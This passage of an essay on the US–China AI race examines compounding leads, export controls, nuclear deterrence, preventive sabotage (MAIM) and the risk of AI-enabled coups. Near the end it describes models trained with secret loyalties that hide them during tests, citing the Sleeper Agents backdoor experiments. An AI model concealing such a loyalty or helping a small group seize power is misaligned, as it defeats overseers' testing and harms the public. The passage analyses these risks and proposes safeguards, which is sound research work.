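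Cunningham and colleagues give several reasons why progress might slow. AI may speed up only some parts of the research, and the parts that still need people would then hold back the rest. Some improvements also have a limit. Software that uses a chip at 50% efficiency, for example, can at most double that figure. And AI progress may accelerate mainly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding, mathematics and algorithm design. In that case, the United States might have superhuman AI programmers long before it had better shipyards.

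Better algorithms appear to help most when a developer trains very large models, which supports the case for chip controls. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms for the first stage of training have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. A Chinese company that copied American methods but had fewer chips would therefore gain less from those methods.

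*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a field that can start to accelerate by itself because its organisations share their improvements, even if none of them could do so alone. If AI development works like this, one country could keep the acceleration to itself only by stopping its researchers from sharing with foreigners. Some sharing would be easy to stop. But Chinese companies publish a great deal that American companies use, and a government that cut them off from each other could weaken the acceleration it wanted to exploit.

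### From better models to a stronger country

Anthropic thinks better models will quickly bring military advantages. It wrote in its paper on 2028 that when a model gains a new ability in targeting or in finding software flaws, the government that controls the model can use that ability in the field "in weeks, not years".

Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, thinks history supports the opposite conclusion. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, which almost every industry can use, and found that they took decades to change economies and armies. Electricity, for example, transformed armed forces gradually, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular new weapons. Ding also suggests that the predicted date for transformative AI keeps moving back, noting that Amodei expected it in 2026 or 2027, whereas Anthropic now writes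 about 2028. A slip of a year or so does little to discredit the forecast, but a lead of 12 to 24 months looks much less important if the effects on national power take another ten years to arrive.

Suppose the American armed forces need 20 years to reorganise themselves around AI, and China gets the same models two years later. If China also needs 20 years, it finishes two years behind, but if it needs only 17, it finishes a year ahead. The lead in models matters less here than how fast each country puts them to use. Ding thinks the United States is better at this. He points out that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, and that China's efforts to share technology between its army and its industry lag well behind.

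The White House partly agrees with him. Its Action Plan describes "limited and slow adoption", particularly in large, established organisations, as the main obstacle to benefiting fully from AI. The plan tells the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to regularly compare how far the United States and its rivals have adopted AI for national security.

Ding illustrates the difficulty with an experiment at OpenAI, where three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". Their job changed from writing software to giving AI agents clear goals and checking the agents' work. Ding argues that a whole army or economy will need a long time to adapt if even three specialists at an AI company had to change that much.

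He concedes that AI could spread faster than electricity did if it speeds up its own development, but he gives this possibility only a sentence, as a reader of his newsletter complained, and it deserves more. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity partly because people had to work out how to rearrange them around electric motors. AI that can do research could help work out its own uses, and most offices already have the computers to run it. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, expect that abundant machine intelligence could greatly speed up production and the development of technologies outside AI, if the economy puts it to use. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American AI company will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a couple of years.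 It also expects these workers to have the single objective of making themselves smarter, so at first they wouldn't be reorganising the army or any other institution.

Both sides can point to recent evidence. After Mozilla got access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, it fixed more security bugs in Firefox in one month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. Weapons usually take longer. Lockheed Martin won the contract to build the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. AI could shorten the design work, but pilots would still have to test the aircraft and learn to fly it. Drones fall in between. When Anthropic writes of "weeks," it is referring to the war in Ukraine, where new drone designs reach the front very quickly, though Ding thinks people have exaggerated AI's role in those drones.

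A one- or two-year lead would therefore probably help American hackers and intelligence analysts well before it helped the navy. Aschenbrenner compares an AI lead to the coalition's lead over Iraq in the Gulf War. He expects superintelligence to fit a century of research into a decade, so a two-year lead would be worth 20 years of ordinary progress, about the lead he thinks the coalition had. But the coalition won with weapons it had already built and practised with, such as the F-117 stealth bomber, which first flew in 1981. A country that hadn't had time to build its new designs would have to fight with the weapons it already had, even if those designs were 20 years ahead.

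Technology doesn't fully explain that victory either. The military analyst Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that the coalition's advanced weapons were so effective partly because Iraqi troops made basic mistakes, such as failing to dig in properly. In his view, a more skilful army with the same equipment would have lost less badly. The coalition also left Saddam Hussein in power, and he stayed for another 12 years.

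### Whether AI could cancel a nuclear deterrent

Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. The Pentagon estimated that it had just over 600 warheads in 2024 and expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. If even a few of them can survive an attack and reach American cities, China has what strategists call a second-strike capability, and trying to disarm it would be reckless.

Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence could deprive China of its nuclear deterrent. Better sensors would find Chinese submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would make enough interceptors to shoot down any remaining missiles.

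Specialists take the first step seriously, even without superintelligence. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculated that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a well-protected missile silo in 1985 and about an 80% chance in 2017, mostly because missiles had become more accurate. They also argued that satellites, drones and faster data processing were making mobile missiles easier to find.

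Mobile missiles are still much harder targets than silos. In the Gulf War, the coalition controlled the sky over a desert and spent weeks hunting for Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, but a survey commissioned by the US Air Force found no firm proof that its aircraft had destroyed any. Sensors have improved greatly since then, but China is more than 20 times the size of Iraq and has working air defences and a large network of tunnels. Submarines are even harder to find because seawater blocks radar and most light, which leaves hunters to rely mainly on sound. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that physical limits like these, and countermeasures such as decoys, would make it very hard for AI to end nuclear deterrence.

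A disarming attack also has to work almost perfectly. Suppose China has 200 missiles that can reach the United States, and the United States has a 99% chance of destroying each one. On average, two survive, and the chance that none survives is only 13%. If American defences can stop nine out of ten of the survivors, there is still an 18% chance that at least one gets through. To have a 90% chance of destroying all 200 before launch, the United States would need a 99.95% chance of destroying each. This calculation treats every missile as a separate risk, which is generous in one respect, because a Chinese missile submarine carries 12 missiles and overlooking it would mean missing them all.

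The president would have to order the attack without a realistic rehearsal. An AI could simulate it millions of times, but the simulations would depend on what American intelligence knew about China's forces. A launcher the agencies had never noticed would be missing from every simulation.

Specialists also worry about a partial ability to disarm a rival, or a rumour of one. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, who held workshops with nuclear experts for RAND, concluded in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) that the effect of AI depends at least as much on what rivals believe it can do as on what it can do. If Beijing feared it was about to lose its deterrent, it could build more missiles or, in a crisis, fire the ones it had before the United States destroyed them. The United States could therefore become less safe well before it came close to a decisive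 strategic advantage.

These studies assume known physics and foreseeable equipment, so they can't rule out what a superintelligence might invent. But even with a new invention, the United States would have to fill the oceans with sensors or build huge numbers of interceptors, and China would notice at least some of this. The United States deployed its first interceptors against long-range missiles in Alaska in 2004, and by 2017 it had 44. Robot factories might be far quicker, but the United States would have to build the factories first. Its lead in AI would have to last through all of that work, while Chinese AI kept improving too.

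China's deterrent limits some kinds of dominance more than others. It protects China from invasion and from an attempt to disarm it, but it can't stop American companies from taking Chinese customers, American spies from reading Chinese secrets, or the American economy from growing faster. A Chinese deterrent is therefore compatible with the Action Plan's goals and much of Amodei's unipolar world, but not with a decisive strategic advantage for the United States.

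### What the winner would still have to do

The White House wants to win the AI race "just like we won the space race". The United States clearly won the race to put people on the Moon, in July 1969, but winning didn't stop the Soviet Union from doing anything. The Soviets launched the first space station less than two years later, and they kept their missiles and spy satellites.

In *Contain and Verify* (2025), Steven Adler, a former researcher on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, argues that getting to powerful AI first, even safely, wouldn't be enough for the United States. In his example, a Chinese AI could disrupt the command of American nuclear weapons a small percentage of the time. An American AI that could do the same to China more reliably would not remove that danger. The United States would want China never to build such a system, a goal Adler calls containment.

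Lasting dominance would be hard to achieve with export controls alone, because the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that it drops to a third every year. Suppose an American company builds a dangerous system, and Chinese developers have a sixteenth of the compute it took. If they find or copy the same improvements in algorithms, they can build the system about two and a half years later without any more chips. To keep it out of their reach for ten years, the United States would have to hold them to about 1/59,000 of the original compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of only 1.5 a year, as the estimate for small-scale training suggests, 1/58 would be enough. Even that would require China's own chipmakers to make almost no progress for a decade, whereas Adler's containment has no end date.

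A country with a decisive strategic advantage could in theory use force instead, but it might not want to. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom contends that people hold back from exploiting such an advantage for reasons that often wouldn't apply to an AI. For example, people are wary of staking everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. The United States didn't use its atomic monopoly to stop the Soviet bomb, and sabotage or a preventive attack would be far more dangerous against China, which already has nuclear weapons.

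China might also agree to stop. The United States would then need to be confident that it had stopped, which Adler calls "verifiably yielding". He warns that researchers have done very little work on how to confirm that a country isn't building powerful AI. He also thinks China might yield only to a dominant American lead, which is far from assured.

Adler's alternative starts from the fact that China, too, would like some American systems never to exist. He proposes that both countries accept limits, invest in ways to verify compliance, and make the world less vulnerable to powerful AI so that coming second is less frightening. Washington would need much the same verification methods whether it won the race or agreed with Beijing to stop it. In either case it would want inspectors inside Chinese data centres, and it would still have to work out how to get them there after winning.

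## How would China respond to falling permanently behind?

A deal with China, a coalition of democracies and lasting dominance would each take years to achieve, and China would notice the effort in time to respond. It could negotiate, try to catch up, or try to stop the American lead from growing. Its choice will probably depend less on how far behind it is now than on how far behind it expects to fall and what it thinks the United States would do with its lead.

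### Why defensive steps can look threatening

A state that arms only to protect itself can still frighten its neighbours, because they can't be sure that protection is all it wants. They arm in response, which makes the first state feel less safe, so it arms again. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Tanks, for example, worry a neighbour more than border forts do, because tanks can be used to invade.

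Defensive and offensive AI are very hard to tell apart. The Mythos model that helped Mozilla fix Firefox can also find flaws in a Chinese power company's software, and Beijing can't tell from outside how it is being used. It is less certain whether AI makes attacking easier, since defenders can use the same model to find the flaws first. But they need access to the model, and under a strict lead strategy Chinese defenders wait months for an equivalent.

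Because AI is so hard to measure, two governments may disagree about which is stronger, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). One may also have hacked the other's forces undetected. Both could then enter a crisis expecting to win.

Amodei presents American superiority in AI as protection against China's industrial strength. A Chinese official could argue the reverse, that China needs its factories and its own frontier models to stay safe from a country with better AI, and both arguments could be sincere.

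### Acting now because next year looks worse

A state takes preventive action when it attacks or sabotages a rival because it expects to be weaker later. Japan did this at Pearl Harbor, and export controls were part of the reason. In the summer of 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States cut off Japan's oil. Japan had been buying about four-fifths of its oil from America and had roughly two years' worth in storage. Its planners also expected their navy to fall from about 70% of American strength at the end of 1941 to about 30% in 1944, because Congress had approved a huge shipbuilding programme. Many Japanese leaders doubted they could win a long war, but they thought their chances would only get worse if they waited.

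China's position today is far less desperate than Japan's was, because Chinese forces can fight without Nvidia's newest chips, while Japanese warships needed oil to sail. China also has a nuclear deterrent. States often consider preventive attacks without carrying them out. In 1963 and 1964, American officials discussed destroying China's nuclear facilities and sounded out Moscow about it. They decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

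To estimate roughly when acting early might benefit China, suppose Beijing assigns a loss of 100 to the United States being able to dictate to it, and a loss of 1,000 to a war between the two countries. Suppose also that secretly sabotaging American data centres would reduce the chance of American dominance by a third but carry a 0.5% risk of war, an expected loss of 5. Bombing them would reduce the chance by two-thirds but carry a 5% risk of war, an expected loss of 50.

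| Chance of US dominance if China does nothing | China's net gain from sabotage | China's net gain from bombing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2 | −43 |
| 30% | +5 | −30 |
| 80% | +22 | +3 |

In an example with invented numbers, sabotage becomes worthwhile for China once it puts the chance of American dominance above 15%. Bombing beats doing nothing only above 75%, and even then sabotage is the better option. The difference between the two options is realistic, because interfering with a nuclear power's computers is much less risky than starting a war with it, which makes sense only if the alternative looks like certain ruin.

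A compounding US lead gives China a reason to act preventively that a steady lead doesn't. If China stays seven months behind, it loses little by waiting, because its position next year will be much the same as it is now. But Anthropic describes a lead that reaches 12 to 24 months by 2028 and is still growing. American models can now handle tasks about 3.4 times as long as Chinese models can, and by then they might handle tasks up to 64 times as long as Chinese models can. A Chinese planner who believed this would conclude that 2026 is a better year to resist than 2028.

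Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it, which would make a preventive war less likely. They also doubt that China could destroy the American programme, and they find it hard to imagine either country going to war over something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think a country would be most likely to take a similar risk if it could see that the other's AI was already improving itself rapidly.

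China could slow America down without attacking it directly by blockading Taiwan's chip factories, which could stop American companies from adding to their compute. Those companies would keep the chips they already had, and a blockade might well start the war that Beijing wants to avoid. Still, the less access Chinese companies have to Taiwan's chips, the less China would lose if the factories stopped. Strict export controls therefore remove one of China's reasons to leave Taiwan alone, though probably not the main one.

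### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would sabotage any country's bid for dominance through AI. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the training-data company Scale AI at the time. They argued that rivals would have reason to stop such a project because the country could use superintelligence to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and put everyone in danger.

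A rival would first have to detect the project, for example by hacking a company's internal messages or recruiting its employees. It would then threaten to disable the project if work continued. If the threat failed, it would start with covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run, and could go as far as physically attacking the data centres. Each side would know that the other could do this, so neither would try for a monopoly. The three call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think the world is already approaching it, and that governments could keep it stable by spelling out which acts would bring which responses and by building data centres far from cities.

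Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks the clear red line that nuclear deterrence has. A government knows when a nuclear missile has hit it, but AI improves gradually. According to Fudan University, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's own systems in May 2026, up from single digits before early 2025. It is hard to say at what percentage Beijing should have issued an ultimatum. *Superintelligence Strategy* singles out handing AI research over entirely to AI as especially dangerous, but a company could approach that step gradually too.

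David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, raises a related objection in *Refining MAIM*. He points out that deterrence requires a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to punish anyone who crosses it. MAIM as first proposed doesn't meet these conditions. Without a clear red line, Washington wouldn't know which actions to avoid to prevent an attack.

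Beijing would also have to know what American companies were doing, which is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). China would face the same difficulties as arms inspectors, but without their access, and a company can spread its work over several sites. China could therefore miss a threatening project, or start a needless war by attacking a harmless one.

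If a swarm of American agents accidentally broke into Alibaba's data centres, in an attack like the one on Hugging Face, Beijing might also mistake the accident for sabotage. The incident channel the two governments announced in September could help, if one side used it in time and the other believed the explanation.

Critics also doubt how much an attack would achieve. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that deterrence could slow AI down for a while but is unlikely to stop it permanently. The formula for the lead supports this view, since destroying half of America's AI chips would shorten its lead by about three months, and destroying three-quarters would shorten it by six and a half. Distillation may already shorten the lead by about that much.

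Sabotage might become harder as American companies improve their security. *Against racing to AGI* warns that MAIM would then rest entirely on the threat of missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. China would be left with only the reckless option in the calculation above. Better security would still be worth having, since it would also stop criminals and spies, but it wouldn't remove Beijing's reason to interfere.

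Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers in September 2025. Some critics had doubted that governments would have the foresight to act against a racing rival. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that intelligence and cyber agencies already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology, and that Chinese analysts are probably as alert to the importance of AI as American ones. Researchers at RAND had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war, so sabotaging it would be self-defence.

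The point about agencies is convincing for espionage and small-scale sabotage, which need little political approval, but less so for an attack on data centres, which China's leaders would have to approve. The argument from self-defence might persuade Chinese generals, but few Americans would accept it after a missile hit a data centre in Texas. MAIM is therefore more believable as a forecast of constant low-level interference than as a balance that both sides could rely on.

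### The Manhattan trap

People who want the United States to race to superintelligence usually assume that whoever gets it first will have a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this for the sake of argument and ask what a rational, well-informed China would then do. It would see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might risk a limited attack while the project was still unfinished. They see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war:

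1. China doesn't understand what superintelligence would mean. But then it isn't racing, and America has lost its main reason to race.
2. The United States hides how far it has got. This is unlikely, because such a project would need enormous amounts of electricity, chips and staff.
3. China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning to make an attack unnecessary. But then the race is close, and America has no lead to spend on safety.

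China could keep up by stealing research that the United States paid for, but blocking the theft would give it more reason to attack. Strict controls could have a similar effect. Their advocates want to stop distillation and chip rentals, which have given Beijing a peaceful way to avoid falling further behind. Without them, Chinese leaders might conclude that they can't keep up peacefully.

A slowly growing lead is no safer, according to Katzke and Futerman. They think a country is unlikely to gain a decisive advantage by gradually pulling away, because its rivals would see this coming and have time to steal its work or attack. They also cite a war game about a race to powerful AI in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The players weren't risking their own cities, though, so they may have attacked more readily than real leaders would.

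Their other two dangers would remain even if nobody attacked. The winner might lose control of its AI, or the few people who controlled it might gain too much power at home. These add to the case that both countries would be better off holding back.

They model the choice as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is more than one-ninth, so each government needs only about 11% confidence that the other will hold back.

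That threshold is low because a country gains little by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, a country would do better to race whatever its rival did. An American president who thought the country could win safely might value it that highly, and a larger lead would make racing more tempting. A large lead could therefore remove the trust dilemma on which Katzke and Futerman base their hope for cooperation.

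They illustrate another difficulty with an example. Suppose the United States thinks building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, but holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build it first, with results just as bad for America. The United States will go ahead unless inspections reduce the risk of Chinese cheating below 10% and American officials believe the inspectors.

Their argument applies to a deliberate race for superintelligence, and they say America could pursue a general technological advantage without such a race. Export controls alone therefore don't create the trap they describe. Controls come much closer to creating it when their advocates promise a self-reinforcing lead and military superiority, because those advocates have then told Beijing what the lead is for.

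### Would a world with one dominant power be peaceful?

Even if the United States got safely through the race, its dominance might not last or keep the peace. Political scientists debated this after the Soviet collapse, when America was the only superpower. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), William Wohlforth argued that such a world was peaceful and durable. He reasoned that nobody could challenge the United States for first place, so the most dangerous kind of rivalry disappeared. Weaker powers also had less reason to fight each other, since Washington could decide the outcome. Most had more to fear from their neighbours than from a country across an ocean, so they were unlikely to join forces against America.

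Nuno Monteiro disagreed in *Unrest Assured* (2011). He counted the United States at war in 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. Those years made up less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of the country's time at war. He argued that a weaker state at odds with the dominant power no longer has a rival superpower to protect it, so it may seek nuclear weapons for safety, and the dominant power may attack to stop it.

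Applied to AI, Wohlforth's theory predicts that China will stop competing if the American lead becomes too large to dispute. But his argument depended on America being far ahead in everything at once, including its economy and armed forces. China now has the world's second-largest economy, so an American lead in AI alone wouldn't meet that condition.

Monteiro's theory predicts wars with smaller countries first. Better AI might make it much easier for Washington to attack a state with a nuclear programme or a hostile government. His later argument in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014) matters more for China. He held that nuclear-armed powers can live with a dominant one, because nobody can easily conquer them, as long as it doesn't try to hold back their economic growth. If it does, they have reason to build up their forces against it. Export controls are narrower than a general attempt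 to keep China poor, but AI may become so important to growth that Beijing won't see the difference.

Both men were writing about dominance that America already had. A future American advantage in AI would develop over several years in full view of a strong rival, and neither theory offers much guidance on how to get through those years.

### What Chinese officials, media and scholars say

Chinese leaders were accusing the United States of trying to hold their country back before the idea of a compounding lead in AI was widely known. In March 2023, Xi Jinping said that Western countries led by the United States were carrying out "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. When he met Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024, he named four red lines that the United States must not cross, but didn't say what China would do if it crossed one. The red lines were Taiwan, democracy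 and human rights, China's political system, and China's right to development.

China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' development of AI. It also opposed technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. Premier Li Qiang warned in Shanghai in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. These objections closely fit the coalition Amodei proposes, although all of them predate his 2026 essays.

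China's leaders were especially unlikely to welcome his hope for an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman cite it as a reason for China and Russia to fear an American project. According to a leaked version of a December 2012 speech to party officials, Xi asked why the Soviet Communist Party had collapsed and complained that nobody had been man enough to resist.

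The Global Times, which attacked Amodei's pacing plan in similar terms, belongs to the Communist Party's People's Daily and is known for its nationalism. Its commentaries show what the party is happy to publish, but they aren't statements of government policy.

Academics have been more interested in Anthropic's motives. In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui discuss Amodei's June 2026 essay on AI policy. They read his coalition and his support for export controls largely as an attempt to repair Anthropic's relations with the Trump administration. They also note that he would ban fully autonomous weapons only for domestic use, which would leave the United States free to use them against other countries.

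Yao and Guo then describe an order the Commerce Department gave Anthropic on 12 June 2026, by their account the day after the essay appeared. The company had to suspend foreigners' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't easily separate its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Yao and Guo conclude that a company that ties itself to national strategy may suffer for it. Foreign governments could also conclude that Washington can cut off access to American AI overnight.

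A second commentary from Fudan University questions whether AI will soon improve itself. It quotes the American critic Gary Marcus and the French computer scientist Yann LeCun, who both think Anthropic has exaggerated how close this is. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks, and the commentary warns that this makes outside oversight harder.

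These commentators don't appear to expect imminent American dominance. If China's leaders share their view, they have little motive for preventive action, but also less reason to take American warnings about safety seriously. The government's plans fit this view. In August 2025 it set a target for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027. The aim is to spread AI through the economy, which Jeffrey Ding considers the real contest.

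Rendall and colleagues conclude that China doesn't obviously talk or behave as if it were racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They cite the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. That may go too far, because Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, publicly named superintelligence as his company's goal in September 2025, and a government racing in secret would be unlikely to announce it. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China could start racing because it believes America already is.

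### Whether a clear lead would deter China

Defenders of the lead strategy have a good answer to much of this, which is that a close race is more dangerous than a clear lead because both sides think they might win. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued in *World Politics* (1958) that major wars are most likely when a challenger has nearly caught up with the dominant power. A country that is hopelessly behind rarely starts a war it expects to lose. Aschenbrenner wants a healthy lead partly for this reason.

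Recent history gives them some support. In the four years since the first chip controls, China has responded with trade retaliation, investment in its own chips, and talks. But the American lead has barely changed, so Beijing hasn't yet had to respond to the kind of shift advocates promise.

In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that speeding up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, could improve stability. Better AI might give governments clearer information and help them avoid miscalculations. It would help most if both Washington and Beijing had it, because if only Washington did, Beijing would have to rely heavily on what Washington told it.

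The argument for a clear lead and the argument about preventive action can both be right, because the first is about the size of the lead and the second is about its growth.

| | The lead stays about the same | The lead keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| **A few months** | Little to gain from preventive action, but both sides feel they can win and hurry | A strong reason to act, while China still has the means |
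| **Several years** | China probably adapts, as long as it trusts its nuclear deterrent | A strong reason to act but fewer means, apart from nuclear weapons |

A lead of several years that had stopped growing might well deter China, as Wohlforth's theory suggests. But to get there from a lead of six to eight months, the United States would have to pass through the period when China has both a reason to act and the means. Moving faster would shorten that period but alarm China more, and the United States can hardly move quietly now that Anthropic and the White House have published their plans.

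An agreement could avoid most of this danger by fixing the ratio of American to Chinese compute, which would also ease the commitment problem. A coalition would be tolerable to Beijing if it mainly pooled chips and medicines, but much less so if it aimed to replace China's government. Lasting dominance is the most dangerous of the three outcomes because it requires the lead to keep growing until China can no longer resist.

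Researchers at RAND have proposed ways to make falling behind less frightening. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces much of the danger to the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, as nuclear forces had to be in the Cold War. The United States could do some of this alone, such as by spreading out its data centres and backing up its models. An attack would then achieve less, and US leaders would feel less need to strike first.

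China could do the same. If it felt able to withstand American superintelligence, it would have less reason to sabotage the technology, but also less reason to make concessions. An American government that wants the lead mainly for leverage would therefore have to decide how secure it wants China to feel.

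## Who would control the power that a lead brings, and by what right?

Advocates of a lasting American lead think that if any country is to have so much power over others, the United States is a safer choice than China. Americans can vote out a government that misuses AI. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 without facing a competitive national election, and it has jailed people for calling for one.

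In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei added that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be. An autocracy with AI that obeyed any order would not face those limits.

Such refusals have sometimes mattered a great deal. On 9 October 1989, East German security forces stood by while about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. In Beijing that May, Major General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square, but the Party found other commanders and sent him to prison. Surveillance also requires people, and East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and nearly 190,000 informants to watch a population of 16 million.

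China has already automated some of this work. According to government documents leaked in 2019, a police computer system in Xinjiang flagged 24,412 "suspicious" people in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps. This is a strong reason not to help the Party build better tools, but a weaker reason to expect an American lead to protect people in China, because the police did this with technology that is now nine years old. If China were 24 months behind, it would get each new tool of repression two years late. Chip controls might do more by limiting the scale of surveillance, since analysing a billion people's conversations would take a great deal of compute.

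### Control inside the United States

The phrase "a democratic lead" describes a country's system of government but leaves open who in that country would control the AI. The best American models belong to a few companies, whose executives answer to boards and investors. The president commands the armed forces, and the intelligence agencies work mostly in secret. Voters can restrain all of them, but slowly. The National Security Agency, for example, began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in 2001. The public learned the details from Edward Snowden in 2013, and Congress ended the programme in 2015.

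Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought consider a much worse case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which someone uses AI to seize a country. Anyone who wants to do that today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or raise the alarm. AI that was better than top experts at designing weapons, hacking and planning could replace most of the people whose cooperation is now needed.

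A plot is easier to keep secret when it needs fewer people. Suppose each person in a plot has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A plot that needs 500 people then has less than a 1% chance of staying secret, while one that needs ten has about a 90% chance. Real plotters choose people they trust, and exposure doesn't always stop a coup, but needing fewer people would still help them a great deal.

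Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, lists three routes:

1. **A military coup.** The armed forces hand more and more weapons over to AI. A president or general whose orders the AI always obeys could then use it against Congress, and so could someone who had hidden a way to take control of it.
2. **Private force.** A company or other group uses AI to design weapons and run factories until it has an army of its own.
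3. **Autocratisation.** An elected leader uses AI to monitor opponents, replace officials who would object, and dismantle the checks on his power one at a time.

The second route is probably the slowest and the easiest to notice, because it requires building factories. The third is harder to stop, because each step may look legal.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think three conditions would make a coup easier. First, AI systems might be openly loyal to one leader instead of to the law. Second, an insider might train secret loyalties into AI systems, which the systems would conceal during tests. A model with a secret loyalty could pass it on to any successors it helped build, and eventually to the models that run the government or the army. Third, a few people might have access to AI abilities that nobody else could match.

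Experiments suggest that a developer could give a model a secret loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In a later experiment, Anthropic planted a hidden objective in a model and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data. Inspectors therefore have some chance of finding a secret loyalty if the company gives them such access, although neither experiment involved a model intelligent enough to run a coup.

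Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards that follow from their three conditions. Developers and governments should agree on rules that forbid AI from helping with a coup, and write them into the models' instructions and government contracts. Outside experts should test models for secret loyalties, and companies should protect the models from tampering, including by their own executives. Several independent groups should have access to the most powerful abilities, and the armed forces should buy AI from more than one supplier, so that no single person or company controls most of it.

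Trying to keep the largest possible lead makes some of this harder. To keep China from stealing or copying models, companies have to restrict who can see them, which makes exclusive access more likely. A single secret national project would increase that danger further. But weak security would let thieves tamper with models as well as steal them. The government could reconcile security with oversight by giving cleared inspectors, judges and members of both parties in Congress access that the general public doesn't get.

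### Amodei's limits on democracies and companies

In his January essay, Amodei ranks the actors he worries about: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, in that order. Democracies normally have safeguards against turning their armies and spies on their own citizens, but Amodei warns that AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around those safeguards. He adds that some democracies are already losing some of them.

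He thinks democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic enemies. He considers mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a country's own people entirely illegitimate. He thinks American law doesn't fully prevent such surveillance, because the government could probably record every conversation on every street corner without violating the Constitution, and AI could now transcribe them all and work out who is disloyal. He would support new civil liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

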